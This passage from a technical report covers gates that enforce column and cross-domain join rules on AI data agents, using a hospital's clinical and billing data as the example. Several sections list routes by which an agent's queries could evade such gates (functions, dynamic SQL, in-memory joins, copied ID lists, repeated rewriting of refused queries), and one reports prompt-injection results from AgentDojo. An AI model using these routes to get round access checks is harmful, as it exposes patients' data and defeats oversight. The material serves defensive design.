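If risk_score is a user-defined function, a small program stored in the database, its body may read Clinical.Diagnoses. The result would then contain clinical information, even though the only table in the tree is labelled Billing. Stored procedures, which are longer programs that a query starts by name, cause the same problem. A program can also assemble SQL while it runs, for example by taking a table's name from a variable, so the full query doesn't exist when the gate checks the program. An agent using Python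 can fetch diagnoses and invoices with two permitted queries and match them in memory, without a join in either query.

*Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (Sangaraju and Vissa, 2026) describes two more cases in which sqlglot can fail to trace columns through ordinary SQL. Without a view's definition, the parser records the view's name but none of the columns behind it. It can also fail on aliases nested through several layers of subqueries, especially when combined with `SELECT *`.

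Recording what happens at run time doesn't close all these gaps. Databricks' *Lineage in Unity Catalog* describes a system that logs which tables and columns feed which others as queries run. The system doesn't record the tables that a function's body reads, it loses the history of a renamed table, and it omits some kinds of temporary view. If a program merges new rows into a temporary table and then saves the result as a permanent one, the record omits the source of the merged rows.

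Nearly all these failures leave labels out, which makes a query look safer than it is. A gate that allowed whatever it couldn't read would therefore mostly err by allowing queries it should block. Denying by default makes it err towards blocking instead. The gate refuses a function unless somebody has reviewed it and declared which labels its result should have. It refuses SQL assembled at run time unless the finished text is sent back for checking. It can allow Python only where the program can't reach the data except through the gate, and even then it has to track labels from one step to the next.

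### How complete the reading has to be

Sangaraju and Vissa measured what happens when the list of columns is incomplete. They studied agents from several departments that share a store of earlier results. For example, Finance calculates a customer churn rate of 0.114 using customers' incomes, which Marketing may not read. The rate reveals no income, so a store that checks only the content of results would give it to Marketing. In their design, each stored result comes with a list of the tables, columns and filters used to calculate it, and a department receives the result only if it may read every sensitive column on the list. This check runs when an agent requests a stored result, not before a new query runs, but it depends on the same analysis of SQL.

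They simulated requests 30 times on a set of five tables and 30 times on the eight tables of TPC-H, a standard database benchmark. A store without the check had leak rates of 18.8% and 25.5%. With complete lists the rate was zero, which follows from the design. The check also reduced how often agents could reuse a stored result, from 95.8% to 82.6% and 81.5%.

Sangaraju and Vissa then removed columns from the lists. With half the columns recorded, the leak rates were 16.3% on the five tables, which left them almost unprotected, and 10.3% on TPC-H. Leaks disappeared at 75% completeness on the five tables and at 90% on TPC-H, where sensitive columns are spread over more joins. They recommend at least 90% completeness. A hospital should probably aim higher, because an agent that keeps rewriting a refused query may end up with one that the parser misreads, and the simulated omissions were not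 designed to get past the check.

They also tried automatic extraction with a real agent. They put sqlglot between the agent and Northwind, a sample database about a fictional trading company, and marked unit price, freight cost, home phone and birth date as sensitive. Agents for four departments made nine requests, using SQL from a language model and some prepared queries. Five requests led to new queries and four received stored results. The check blocked two attempts to reuse a result, and no sensitive column leaked. Nine requests show that the parts work together, but are too few to estimate how often sqlglot would miss a column in a hospital's queries.

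If extraction fails, the system treats the result as depending on every sensitive column. Sangaraju and Vissa argue that gaps in the parser's coverage therefore cause too much blocking rather than leaks, but this is true only when the parser reports a failure. With an unexpanded view, it reports success and returns a harmless-looking name, so the safeguard isn't triggered. The algorithm above avoids this by refusing any name it can't trace to a labelled table.

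### Enforcing column rules while the model writes SQL

Another approach prevents the model from writing a forbidden query. A language model writes SQL one token at a time, giving each possible next token a score. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) describes PCC-SQL, a system that follows the query as the model writes it. Whenever a column name comes next, PCC-SQL sets the scores of all forbidden columns to minus infinity, so the model can't choose them. If no permitted column remains, the system refuses the request.

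What is forbidden depends on how the query would use the column. Each column has one of four policies, and there are four possible uses:

| Policy | Output, grouping or sorting | Join condition | Filter condition | Inside COUNT, SUM or AVG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| ConditionOnly | no | yes | yes | no |
| AggregateOnly | no | no | no | yes |
| Hidden | no | no | no | no |

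If salary is AggregateOnly, for example, the model can't list individual salaries but can still write AVG(salary). A ban on the column would block both.

Miyamoto and colleagues tested this by adding column policies to 1,034 questions from the Spider benchmark and 1,534 from BIRD, both of which require a model to translate questions into SQL. They called the results Spider-CU and BIRD-CU. A program assigned the policies based on the columns' names and how existing queries use them. The test covered three open models: DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5 Coder.

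When the prompt only stated the policy, the models violated it in 4.8% to 42.4% of outputs on Spider-CU and 1.0% to 39.5% on BIRD-CU. The larger Qwen model had the lowest rates but refused most of the questions. With PCC-SQL, no output violated the policy, and the models produced a compliant query that ran for 64.8% to 88.7% of questions on Spider-CU and 49.0% to 78.0% on BIRD-CU. For the larger Qwen model, this share rose from 25.8% to 80.6% on Spider-CU and from 6.0% to 76.6% on BIRD-CU. Checking outputs afterwards and asking for up to three new attempts was less reliable, as Claude Opus 4.5 still violated the policy in 0.5% of outputs on Spider-CU and 5.0% on BIRD-CU.

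A compliant query can still give the wrong answer. Among questions whose natural query was permitted, the larger Qwen model with PCC-SQL returned the correct result for 48.2% on Spider-CU and 18.2% on BIRD-CU. PCC-SQL also excludes several common SQL features, including unions and CASE expressions. It works only with models whose token scores the organisation can change.

More importantly for the hospital, "no violations" refers to the permissions in the table. Suppose the diagnosis code is ConditionOnly and the patient number is Public. The model may then write this:

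```
SELECT patient_id
FROM Clinical.Diagnoses
WHERE code = 'F32'
```

PCC-SQL would count this query as safe, although it lists every patient with depression. Under the method of De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues, the filter exposes the code column, so a person without permission for that column couldn't receive the list. PCC-SQL's permissions also apply to one column at a time, so they can't allow access to two patient-number columns separately while forbidding a comparison between them. PCC-SQL restricts only the SQL that its own model writes, so the hospital would still need a gate at the database.

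### Plans in a small language

Many of the parser's blind spots exist because SQL and Python allow so much. An organisation can instead require the agent to write its plan in a language with no room for hidden operations. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, designed one with six kinds of step:

- **Retrieve** loads a result that an earlier request stored.
- **Tool** calls an outside tool, and is the only step that can change anything outside the plan.
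- **Quarantined model** has a separate language model, which can't use tools, extract information from text.
- **Display** shows something to the user.
- **Condition** chooses between two branches.
- **Loop** repeats steps for each item in a list.

A step's inputs can be fixed values, earlier results, or lists and records built from them, but not formulas or user-defined functions, so the checker can find every dependency in the plan's text. The planning model writes the whole plan before any tool runs and never receives the tools' outputs.

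Each value has a confidentiality label *C*, which states how secret it is, and an integrity label *I*, which states how far the system trusts its source. A value that depends on two others takes the stricter secrecy and the lower trust. Data may flow from a source *s* to a destination *d* only if

*C(s)* ≤ *C(d)* and *I(d)* ≤ *I(s)*

The destination must be cleared for the data's secrecy level, and the data must be at least as trustworthy as the destination requires.

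Suppose the hospital's agent plans to read patient 102's diagnosis and, if the code is F32, save the word "yes" in the partner's bucket. The word contains no clinical data, but the partner could infer the diagnosis from its presence. SPA's checker keeps a running label for the current branch and applies it to every step inside. When the checker reaches the condition, it adds the diagnosis's label to the running label, so the save step counts as Clinical. The checker then rejects the plan before the agent has read anything.

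The checker goes through the plan once, and a violation at a tool step ends the request. If only a display step breaks the rules, SPA hides the offending item and shows the rest. The planning model cannot revise a rejected plan, because repeated feedback could lead it to an unsafe version that passes.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 workplace, chat, travel and banking tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that agents read. Attacks succeeded in 0.4% of 949 runs without the label check and in none with it, so most of the protection came from planning before reading any outside data. When there were no attacks, the label check reduced the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. It stopped about 53% of all runs.

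Most rejected plans failed the integrity half of the check, typically because they used text from an untrusted source as an input to a trusted action. Ordinary work, such as paying the amount stated in a supplier's invoice, often requires this. The hospital's export rule needs only the confidentiality half, which might block much less. Girrens and Wang switched both halves on and off together, so their experiment doesn't show how much the confidentiality half would block alone.

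SPA also assigns its policies to whole tools. A tool that can run any SQL query would need a label strict enough for the most sensitive table it can reach, so even a harmless count of invoices would be labelled Clinical. To avoid this, the hospital could have the SQL check work out a label for each query and pass it to the plan checker. Both checks would still depend on correct sink labels. If somebody marked the partner's bucket as approved for Clinical data, the plan to save "yes" there would pass the confidentiality check.

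## Blocking joins between domains

A static check can list the domains a query reads and the columns it compares. To enforce the hospital's join rule, the gate also needs a definition of what counts as joining Clinical with Billing, and the obvious definitions give different results on ordinary queries.

### What a link reveals

Billing staff know who patient 102 is because they post the invoices, but they don't know why the patient came to the hospital. A clinical analyst who counts cases can see that patient 102 has the code F32 but has no reason to know who the patient is.

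| Data a reader has | What the reader learns about patient 102 |
| --- | --- |
| Billing.Invoices | A person whom the billing staff can name owes 250 |
| Clinical.Diagnoses | Somebody with the number 102 has a depressive episode |
| Both tables, matched on patient_id | A person whom the billing staff can name has a depressive episode and owes 250 |

Neither table contains the fact in the last line. Linkage harm is the harm such a fact can do, for example if a debt collector uses the diagnosis to pressure the patient.

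A shared patient number makes the match easy, but if both tables recorded the time of each visit, the times alone would be enough to match many of the records.

### Three definitions of a cross-domain join

A gate could treat a query as a cross-domain join of Clinical and Billing in any of these cases:

- **Same query:** the query reads at least one table from each domain.
- **Same row:** rows from both domains contribute to at least one row of the output.
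- **Same identifier:** at some step, the query uses an identifier to match records in one domain with records in the other.

Suppose Clinical and Billing numbered their patients separately and nobody had a key matching the two sets of numbers. Under a more exact version of the same-identifier definition, a query links patients' records if and only if its answer would then differ in more than the patient numbers themselves.

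The definitions give these verdicts on five queries:

| Query | Same query | Same row | Same identifier | Does it link a patient's records? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inner join of diagnoses and invoices on patient_id | block | block | block | yes |
| UNION ALL that lists the diagnoses and then the invoices | block | allow | allow | no |
| Invoices whose patient_id is IN a subquery on diagnoses (or the same test with EXISTS) | block | block, if provenance covers rows used only in a condition | block | yes |
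| Invoices whose patient_id is in a typed list, such as (102) | allow | allow | allow | yes, if the list came from Clinical |
| The number of diagnoses next to the total unpaid amount | block | block | allow | no |

The same-query definition blocks more than it should, including the union and the two totals, neither of which matches a diagnosis to a bill. But the gate needs only the table names to apply it, and if the gate can resolve those names, it catches every cross-domain join within a single query.

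Under the same-row definition, whether the gate blocks a query can depend on how the results are laid out. The two totals share one output row, so every diagnosis and every unpaid invoice contributed to that row, and the gate blocks the query. If the agent used UNION ALL to put the totals in two rows, the gate would allow the query, although the manager would learn the same thing.

This definition can also under-block, depending on how the gate works out provenance. With an IN subquery, the output may contain only Billing columns, and a tool that tracked only copied values would find no diagnoses behind them. DAPLab's data flow control avoids this by rewriting IN and EXISTS as inner joins, which puts the diagnoses back into the provenance. Negative conditions are harder:

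```
SELECT patient_id, amount
FROM Billing.Invoices
WHERE patient_id NOT IN
  (SELECT patient_id FROM Clinical.Diagnoses WHERE code = 'F32')
```

This query returns only patient 101's invoice. Anyone with the full list of invoices can see that patient 102 is missing and infer that patient 102 has an F32 diagnosis. Yet no F32 diagnosis contributed to patient 101's row, which appears because patient 101 has no such diagnosis. DAPLab notes that there is no generally accepted way to express provenance for such operations, and its current system leaves them out. The same-identifier definition covers the query because the condition compares patient numbers from the two domains.

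The same-identifier definition fits the hospital's rule best, but a gate can easily apply it too narrowly. If the hospital had a table of patients, a query could join diagnoses to patients and patients to invoices without ever comparing a diagnosis with an invoice directly. The gate therefore has to follow chains of comparisons. A query can also link records without any join condition:

```
SELECT patient_id, MAX(code) AS code, MAX(amount) AS amount
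FROM (SELECT patient_id, code, NULL AS amount
      FROM Clinical.Diagnoses
      UNION ALL
      SELECT patient_id, NULL, amount
      FROM Billing.Invoices) AS t
GROUP BY patient_id
```

The inner part stacks the two tables, and the grouping then merges rows with the same patient number. The result is E11 and 400 for patient 101, and F32 and 250 for patient 102, as an inner join would give. A static check that collects links only from join and filter conditions would miss this link. It should also record a link whenever a grouping column takes identifiers from both domains. It should do the same for a plain UNION, which removes duplicates by comparing whole rows, and for INTERSECT, which keeps only the rows that two queries have in common.

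Somebody also has to decide which columns count as identifiers. A report might join daily diagnosis counts with daily takings by date. On a busy day this reveals nothing about any one patient, but on a day with a single patient it links that patient's diagnosis to a payment. The gate will allow that link if the hospital doesn't label dates as identifiers, but will block the report for every day if it does. A reasonable compromise is to use the same-identifier definition where the gate can trace every comparison, and the same-query definition where it can't.

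None of the definitions covers a list of patient numbers that the agent types into a query. The agent could ask Clinical for the patients with diagnosis code F32, receive patient number 102, and then ask Billing for that patient's invoices. Each query reads only one domain, so to block the second one the gate would have to track where the number came from. The hospital could instead give each domain its own patient numbers and keep the key where the agent can't read it. A list copied from Clinical would then match nobody in Billing, if the two sets of numbers don't overlap. The agent could still match records on times or dates.

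When the gate blocks a join, the manager may still have a legitimate question. Ahmed lists three possible responses to a question that mixes permitted and barred data: reject it, answer the permitted part with an explanation, or ask the user to narrow it. For the hospital, the permitted part could be the two separate totals.

### The Chinese Wall model

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) describes a model that allows or denies each request based on what the person has already read. It formalises a rule that financial analysts may not advise a company if they have inside information about a competitor.

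The model sorts data into three levels. An object is a file about one company. A company dataset contains all the objects about that company. A conflict class groups the datasets of companies that compete with each other. The system also keeps a matrix that records which user has read which object. A user may read a new object *r* only if this holds for every object *c* that the user has read before:

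*x(c)* ≠ *x(r)* or *y(c)* = *y(r)*

Here *x* is the object's conflict class and *y* is its company dataset. In words, the new object must belong to a different conflict class or to the same company.

A new analyst may start with any company. After reading about Oil Company A, the analyst may still read about Bank A but not about Oil Company B. If the analyst had started with Oil Company B, the model would have blocked Oil Company A instead. Brewer and Nash contrast this with the Bell-LaPadula model, a military scheme that compares fixed clearances with fixed labels. If an analyst falls ill and a manager wants a colleague to take over one of the accounts, the manager can't tell from the colleague's clearance whether the change is safe, because it doesn't record which files the colleague has already opened.

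If the hospital put Clinical and Billing in one conflict class, an agent that had read a diagnosis could never read an invoice. This would block the inner join, the subquery and the typed list. It would also stop the agent from matching the two tables in its own code, because it could never hold both. But the model over-blocks more than any of the three definitions. The manager could no longer count cases in the morning and chase debts in the afternoon, although both tasks are permitted.

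The hospital could soften this by clearing the history after each task, but then a user could get round the rule by splitting the work into two tasks. Brewer and Nash argue that the history has to belong to the human user, because a separate history for each combination of user and program would let one person open both datasets through different programs. Keeping a separate history for each agent session would leave the same gap, since the manager could start a second session.

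Conflict classes also work better for competitors than for departments. Each dataset belongs to exactly one class, so if Clinical conflicts with Billing and Billing conflicts with HR, Clinical must also conflict with HR. But the hospital might want to combine Clinical and HR data to plan staffing. A list of forbidden pairs can block the first two combinations and still allow this one.

The model also restricts writing, because information can travel through a third dataset. One analyst could copy information about Oil Company A into Bank A's files, where a colleague who works on Oil Company B could read it. Brewer and Nash therefore allow a write only if the user can read no sensitive data from any other dataset. An agent that had read both Clinical and HR data couldn't save its staffing report anywhere. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, points out that under this rule a user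 can get write access to only one object, and only early on. Kessler's alternative lets the conflicts change over time and prevents indirect flows by adding more walls.

These restrictions do not apply to disguised data. Everyone may read a special dataset of information that no longer identifies a company, as long as it contains enough data that readers cannot work out the source. Such a dataset could include hospital-wide totals, but not the manager's total for one depressed patient.

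### Join bans inside a database

Companies that buy data face a problem closer to the hospital's, because a seller may let them use a dataset but not combine it with others. In *Stop That Query! The Need for Managing Data Use* (2013), Upadhyaya, Anderson and colleagues observed that only contracts enforced such restrictions, and that people checked compliance by hand, if at all. *Automatic Enforcement of Data Use Policies with DataLawyer* (Upadhyaya, Balazinska and Suciu, 2015) presents the system that followed, and begins with an informal survey of 13 data providers, whose terms of use averaged 4,489 words. The map company Navteq prohibited customers from overlaying its data with any other data. Yelp let customers show its ratings beside other providers' ratings but not blend them. The terms of MIMIC-II, a database of intensive-care records, prohibited queries that try to identify an individual.

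DataLawyer sits between the user and a PostgreSQL database and handles each query in three steps:

1. It adds provisional entries to a usage log. The log has a table of users, a table called Schema that records which input columns supplied each output column, and a table called Provenance that records which input rows contributed to each output row. DataLawyer fills in only the tables that the policies need.
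2. It runs the policies. Each policy is itself an SQL query on the log and the database, and any row that it returns signals a violation.
3. If no policy returns a row, DataLawyer runs the user's query. Otherwise it rejects the query, shows the policy's error message and discards the provisional entries.

A version of the Navteq policy for the hospital would look like this:

```
SELECT DISTINCT 'Clinical and Billing may not be combined'
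FROM Schema p1, Schema p2
WHERE p1.ts = p2.ts
  AND p1.irid = 'Clinical.Diagnoses'
  AND p2.irid = 'Billing.Invoices'
```

The column `ts` holds the time of the query, which also serves as the query's identifier, and `irid` holds the name of an input table. The policy returns a row if both tables supplied output columns to the same query.

That is close to the same-query definition, except that it ignores tables used only in conditions. It would reject a harmless union of patient numbers from the two tables. It would also allow the agent's earlier query for the unpaid bills of patients with depression, because both output columns came from Billing. An administrator could block that query by using the Provenance table to reject any query in which both inputs contributed to the same output row. This is the same-row definition, and it takes much longer to check.

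Upadhyaya and colleagues measured how much DataLawyer delays queries on 21 GB of MIMIC-II data. One policy barred a user from joining a table of orders with any table but one. Under this policy, a query that normally took 170 milliseconds took 198 to 212. The delay was negligible for a 1.8-second query, and for a 16-millisecond query it stayed below 50 milliseconds, which a person would hardly notice. With a policy that needed the Provenance table, the 170-millisecond query took 643 to 685 milliseconds, about four times as long, because DataLawyer has to run an expanded version of the query first to find the provenance.

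DataLawyer can check a join ban without searching its log, because the ban depends only on the current query. If it searched the whole log for every query, the delay would grow over time. When Upadhyaya and colleagues turned off the optimisation that recognises policies that depend only on the current query, the time for the Provenance policy rose from 1.4 seconds on the first run to 11.8 seconds on the twentieth. These experiments timed the checks and didn't count missed violations, so they show that a join ban can be checked quickly but not how many forbidden joins it would catch.

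DataLawyer also assumes honest users. Upadhyaya and colleagues acknowledge that a patient, malicious user could extract all the data without breaking any policy and then combine them elsewhere. A data agent could do the same without bad intent, because splitting a failed query into two simpler ones is a normal way to fix an error.

### Combining personal data under EU law

Article 5(2) of the EU's Digital Markets Act is a join rule for some of the world's largest companies. It applies to gatekeepers, which the European Commission designates because businesses depend on their platforms to reach customers. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a gatekeeper may not do any of the following:

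- use personal data for its advertising services if the data come from people using third-party services that rely on its platform;
- combine personal data from one of its core platform services, such as a social network, with personal data from any other service, whether its own or a third party's;
- cross-use personal data from a core platform service in its other, separate services, or the reverse;
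- sign people in to its other services in order to combine their data.

The ban on cross-use covers more than the three definitions of a join. If a company copied a list of user numbers from one service and used it to select people in another, it would be cross-using the data even though no single query read data from both services.

The main exception is consent. The gatekeeper must give each user a specific choice, and the consent must meet the standard set by the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. If a user refuses, the gatekeeper may not ask again for the same purpose more than once within a year. It may also rely on three other GDPR grounds where they apply: a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, or a task in the public interest. These rules apply regardless of how many people are involved.

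The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) describes the best-known case, in which Meta gave EU users of Facebook and Instagram a choice between paying a subscription and letting it combine their data for personalised advertising. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million for breaking Article 5(2), because users had no equivalent service that used less of their data and couldn't consent freely. Meta has appealed the decision (Meta, 2026). In December 2025 it committed to offering a third option with less personalised advertising from January 2026. BEUC (2026), a European consumer organisation, argues that the new version still breaks the law and has called for periodic penalty payments.

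A program could decide part of this. If the catalogue labels each table with its service, a gate can detect a query that combines data from two services. It can also look up whether each user has consented and compare dates to enforce the one-year limit. Microsoft and Alphabet have introduced consent screens, and the European Commission reports that a significant percentage of users withheld their consent, so the lookup matters in practice.

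But a gate that found "yes" in Meta's consent records would have allowed the combinations that led to the fine. The dispute was about whether the "yes" was a free choice, which only a regulator or a court could settle. The boundaries between services can also need a legal ruling. In June 2026 the EU's General Court held that Messenger is "distinct from the Facebook social network", according to NewsGhana's *Meta Loses Messenger Case But Wins On Marketplace*. A gate can apply that boundary only after somebody has added it to the labels. Guidelines on how the Digital Markets Act and the GDPR fit together might settle some of these questions in advance. The Brussels Times' *EU evaluates public feedback on merging digital markets, GDPR enforcement* reports that the authorities expected to adopt the final version in the last quarter of 2026.

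### Matching government records in the United States

The US Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which amended the Privacy Act of 1974, regulates computerised comparisons of government records about people. It covers comparisons that federal agencies use to check whether somebody is entitled to a federal benefit or to recover payments and debts under a benefit programme, as well as certain comparisons of federal personnel and payroll records. Its focus on comparing records makes it closest to the same-identifier definition.

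Under the Act, an agency may disclose records for a matching programme only if the parties have a written agreement that sets out the purpose, the legal authority, the records involved and the procedures for checking the results. The agency's Data Integrity Board must approve the agreement, which lasts up to 18 months and can be extended by up to a year. Before the agency cuts or refuses a benefit because of a match, it generally has to verify the information independently and give the person a chance to contest it.

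Several kinds of matching are exempt, including:

- matches that produce aggregate statistics without personal identifiers;
- matches for research, if nobody may use the data to make decisions about specific individuals;
- matches by a criminal law enforcement agency that has already begun a specific investigation of a named person;
- certain matches for tax administration and for security checks on staff.

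The Act's exemption for statistics makes it more lenient than the hospital's rule, which has no such exemption. A federal agency running the manager's query about unpaid bills by diagnosis could perhaps have relied on the exemption, because the result (F32, 250) contains no patient number.

A gate could check that an agreement exists, names both sets of records and hasn't expired. It could also hold any cut in benefits until a caseworker recorded an independent check. But it couldn't determine the purpose of a match from the SQL. An agency could run the same comparison of payroll and benefit records for research or to find people whose benefits it could cut, and only the second use would need an agreement. Someone at the agency would have to declare the purpose before the query ran, and the gate would have to rely on that declaration without being able to verify it.

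## Rules whose exceptions depend on the rows

The hospital's join rule forbids linking Clinical with Billing data unless the patient is in Consents. A gate can find the link by reading the query, but it can't tell whether the exception applies. Take a query that lists diagnoses next to bills:

```
SELECT d.patient_id, d.code, i.amount
FROM Clinical.Diagnoses AS d
JOIN Billing.Invoices AS i ON d.patient_id = i.patient_id
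```

The result has rows for patient 101, who has consented, and patient 102, who hasn't. A gate that has only the query text must allow both rows or refuse both.

Even if the gate required every such query to reference Consents, a query could still return patients who didn't agree. The condition `d.patient_id NOT IN (SELECT patient_id FROM Consents)` references the table and returns exactly those patients. A left join to Consents returns all patients, because it keeps those with no match there.

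DAPLab's data flow control rewrites the query before the database runs it. The rewritten query does the same work but also tests each row of the result against the stored rows behind it. It can drop a row or abort before the agent receives anything or the database saves anything. Summers and colleagues proposed the approach in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* in December 2025, with a small policy language called FlowGuard. The 2026 version has a fuller language, PGN (Provenance Guard Notation), and a program called Passant that rewrites the queries.

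### Which stored rows produced a result

The test relies on a notation for provenance from Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*. To try it out, add a patient 103 to the hospital's data and give each stored row a name:

| Patient | Diagnosis | Invoice | In Consents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 101 | d1: E11 | i1: 400, paid | yes |
| 102 | d2: F32 | i2: 250, unpaid | no |
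| 103 | d3: F32 | i3: 90, unpaid | yes |

The manager asks again which diagnoses leave the most money unpaid. The join matches d2 with i2 and d3 with i3, and the grouping adds the two amounts into a single row, F32 with 340. The provenance of that row is

d2 × i2 + d3 × i3

A multiplication sign means the query joined the rows, and a plus sign means it merged results it had reached separately. Each product is called a monomial and lists one combination of input rows. An output row therefore has a bag of monomials, which is a collection that can contain duplicates. The row (F32, 340) contains no patient number, but its first monomial shows that the query linked patient 102's diagnosis to patient 102's debt.

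A list of contributing rows would lose information. Green and colleagues give an example in which two output rows have the same contributors, r and s. The first has the provenance 2s² + rs, so the query can produce it in three ways, two of which use only s. The second has 2r² + rs, so every way of producing it uses r. Removing the stored row r would therefore eliminate the second output row but not the first.

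This difference matters for consent. *Worst-case Analysis for Interactive Evaluation of Boolean Provenance* (Amarilli and Amsterdamer, 2022) studies shared databases whose contributors decide separately whether others may use their rows. In its model, an output row has consent if the query would still return it from the consented rows alone. If the manager wanted only a list of codes with unpaid bills, patient 103's consented rows would be enough to put F32 on the list, so the model would release it. The hospital's rule would not, because the query also linked patient 102's records. The row with the total of 340 has no consent under either rule, because the consented rows alone give 90. The hospital's rule is stricter because it forbids the linking itself, whatever the answer reveals.

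The form of the provenance also affects how many people would have to be asked if their consents weren't on file. If everyone behind a row must agree, one refusal is enough to decide the outcome, but in the worst case everyone has to be asked. Fewer questions can be enough when a row has several overlapping derivations. For example, Amarilli and Amsterdamer give the expression (w and x) or (x and y) or (y and z). Asking x and y first means that at most three of the four people have to be asked.

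### The same verdict whatever the plan

A database can usually answer a query in several ways, and it picks the one it expects to be fastest. Say that patient 102 has a second unpaid invoice, i4. The database could match d2 with each invoice and then add the amounts. It could also add up the patient's invoices first and then join the total to d2. The manager gets the same number, but the two plans lead to different expressions:

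d2 × i2 + d2 × i4

d2 × (i2 + i4)

A policy that counted products would find two in the first and one in the second. If it required at least two, the same query could pass one day and fail the next, only because the table had grown and the database had switched plans. Nobody could write dependable rules this way, because a rule's author can't know which plan the database will choose for a future query.

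Data flow control therefore treats every expression as if its brackets had been multiplied out, so both plans give the first form. A policy can refer only to the resulting monomials. Ang and colleagues call this property optimiser-invariance ("optimiser" is another name for the planner).

### How to state a policy

A policy consists of the source tables *S*, a test *B* and an action *F* for rows that fail. Let *M(o)* be the monomials of an output row *o*. If the query doesn't read all the tables in *S*, the policy doesn't apply. If it does, the new result is

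{ *o* : *B(M(o))* is true } ∪ { *F(o)* : *B(M(o))* is false and *F(o)* ≠ ⊥ }

Rows that pass stay as they are. For a row that fails, *F* returns either a replacement or ⊥, which removes the row. The test first summarises the monomials, for example by counting the different patients in them, and then checks whether the summary meets a condition.

PGN has a clause for each part, and some extra ones:

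| Clause | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| SOURCE | The tables whose use brings the policy into play |
| REQUIRED | Added to a source: every row written must derive from at least one row of that table |
| SINK | The table being written to; the policy then covers only inserts and updates there |
| DIMENSION | Other tables that the test may consult, such as a list of users and their roles |
| CONSTRAINT | The test |
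| ON FAIL | REMOVE drops the row, KILL cancels the query, and an administrator can supply other actions |

DAPLab's policy for the tax agent that may deduct only half the cost of a business meal looks like this, with R and E as short names for the two tables:

```
SOURCE Receipts R
SINK Expenses E
CONSTRAINT R.cat <> 'Meal' OR E.biz_use <= 0.5
ON FAIL REMOVE
```

The column biz_use holds the share of a cost that the agent claims as a business expense. The policy applies when a query reads Receipts and writes to Expenses. It drops a new expense if the agent claims more than half and its receipt is for a meal.

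A companion policy stops the agent from inventing expenses. It makes Receipts a REQUIRED source, and the expense must have the same id as the receipt. DAPLab explains that an expense copied by hand from a genuine receipt would still violate the policy, because the new row wouldn't derive from the stored one.

Policies can also compare the old and new versions of a row. A hospital might allow an invoice to go from "unpaid" to "paid" but never back. Passant's developers tested such a rule on 1,000 items with 1,000 updates, 30% of them invalid. Passant blocked all the invalid updates and allowed the rest.

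When several policies apply, a row must pass them all. If they call for different actions, cancelling the query takes precedence over removing the row, which takes precedence over changing it. A constraint can call a language model, for instance to judge whether a vaguely worded receipt is for a meal. That judgement can be wrong, but as Summers and colleagues point out in *Environment Steering*, the rest of the check remains deterministic.

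### A consent rule for the hospital

Summers and colleagues mention consent records as one use of DIMENSION. But in PGN, each monomial must match a single row of the DIMENSION table, for example through a foreign key (a column whose values each refer to one row of another table), unless the table has only one row.

The hospital's Consents table doesn't meet this condition, because it lists only the patients who agreed. The monomial d2 × i2 would have no match and would drop out of the test, leaving only d3 × i3, which passes. The manager would then receive the total of 340, which includes patient 102's debt.

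The hospital needs a table ConsentStatus(patient_id, agreed) with exactly one row for every patient, and the value "false" for anyone who hasn't signed. The rule could then look like this. It is an illustration in the style of PGN, not a policy that its developers have published or tested:

```
SOURCE Clinical.Diagnoses D, Billing.Invoices I
DIMENSION ConsentStatus C  -- matched by the foreign key D.patient_id
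CONSTRAINT BOOL_AND(C.agreed)
ON FAIL REMOVE
```

BOOL_AND is true only if every value it receives is true. For the row (F32, 340), it receives "false" for patient 102 and "true" for patient 103, so the row is removed. In the query at the start of this section, each patient has a separate row, and only patient 102's is removed. If patient 102 signs the form on Tuesday and somebody changes one value in ConsentStatus, the manager gets the full total on Wednesday without anyone editing the policy.

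The rule looks up only the patient in the diagnosis row. This is enough when a query joins on patient_id. A query that matched records by visit time could join patient 101's diagnosis to patient 102's bill, and the hospital would have to look up both patients to catch this.

REMOVE also acts on whole rows of the result, so it doesn't recalculate the total without patient 102, although 90 would be a lawful answer. In *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, Summers and colleagues list removing single monomials as future research. For now, the agent can get the lawful answer by joining to Consents in its own query, because the output row then depends only on patient 103's records and passes.

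Error messages can reveal the data a rule is meant to protect. In DAPLab's tax example, the agent receives a warning when Passant drops a row. Suppose the agent asks for patient 102's bills with the added condition `d.code = 'F32'`. A warning would mean that such a row existed, so the agent would learn the diagnosis without receiving the row. KILL has the same weakness, because it cancels a query only if some row fails. For this rule, the hospital should probably remove rows without a warning and attach the same notice that some patients may be missing to every query that joins the two domains. The manager then knows that the list may be incomplete but learns nothing about any one patient.

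### Minimum group sizes

To enforce a minimum group size, a policy can count the people in the monomials. A rule that every figure from clinical data must cover at least ten patients could read as follows (again an illustration):

```
SOURCE Clinical.Diagnoses D
CONSTRAINT COUNT(DISTINCT D.patient_id) >= 10
ON FAIL REMOVE
```

The rule needs DISTINCT because a patient with ten invoices would appear in ten monomials after a join with Billing. Without DISTINCT, the rule would count that patient as a group of ten.

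FlowGuard already had a policy of this type. If the user has the role "Public", it drops any output row drawn from fewer than three people's data. Summers and colleagues took the number three from a US federal committee's standard for public statistical reports. The tax agent's version in PGN requires receipts from at least two different users, and it exempts administrators by looking up the current user's role in a DIMENSION table.

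Some laws do the opposite and forbid large mixed groups. The US Every Student Succeeds Act requires education agencies to report test scores separately by ethnicity, disability and other characteristics, so that an average can't hide a group that is doing badly. Summers and colleagues turn this into a policy that counts the different ethnicities behind each output row and cancels the query if the count isn't one. They say medical researchers have often neglected this separation, for example by combining Asian Americans with Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, which conceals large differences in cancer rates.

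An agency may have to follow both kinds of rule at once, keeping groups separate and suppressing those that are too small, as DAPLab notes of federal education reports. When a small school divides its pupils into more groups, more of those groups fall below the minimum size, so a report that follows both rules may have few figures left.

### Moving the check into the query

The direct way to enforce any of these policies is to record a result's full provenance and then inspect it. DataLawyer does this, which is why its provenance policy slowed queries so much.

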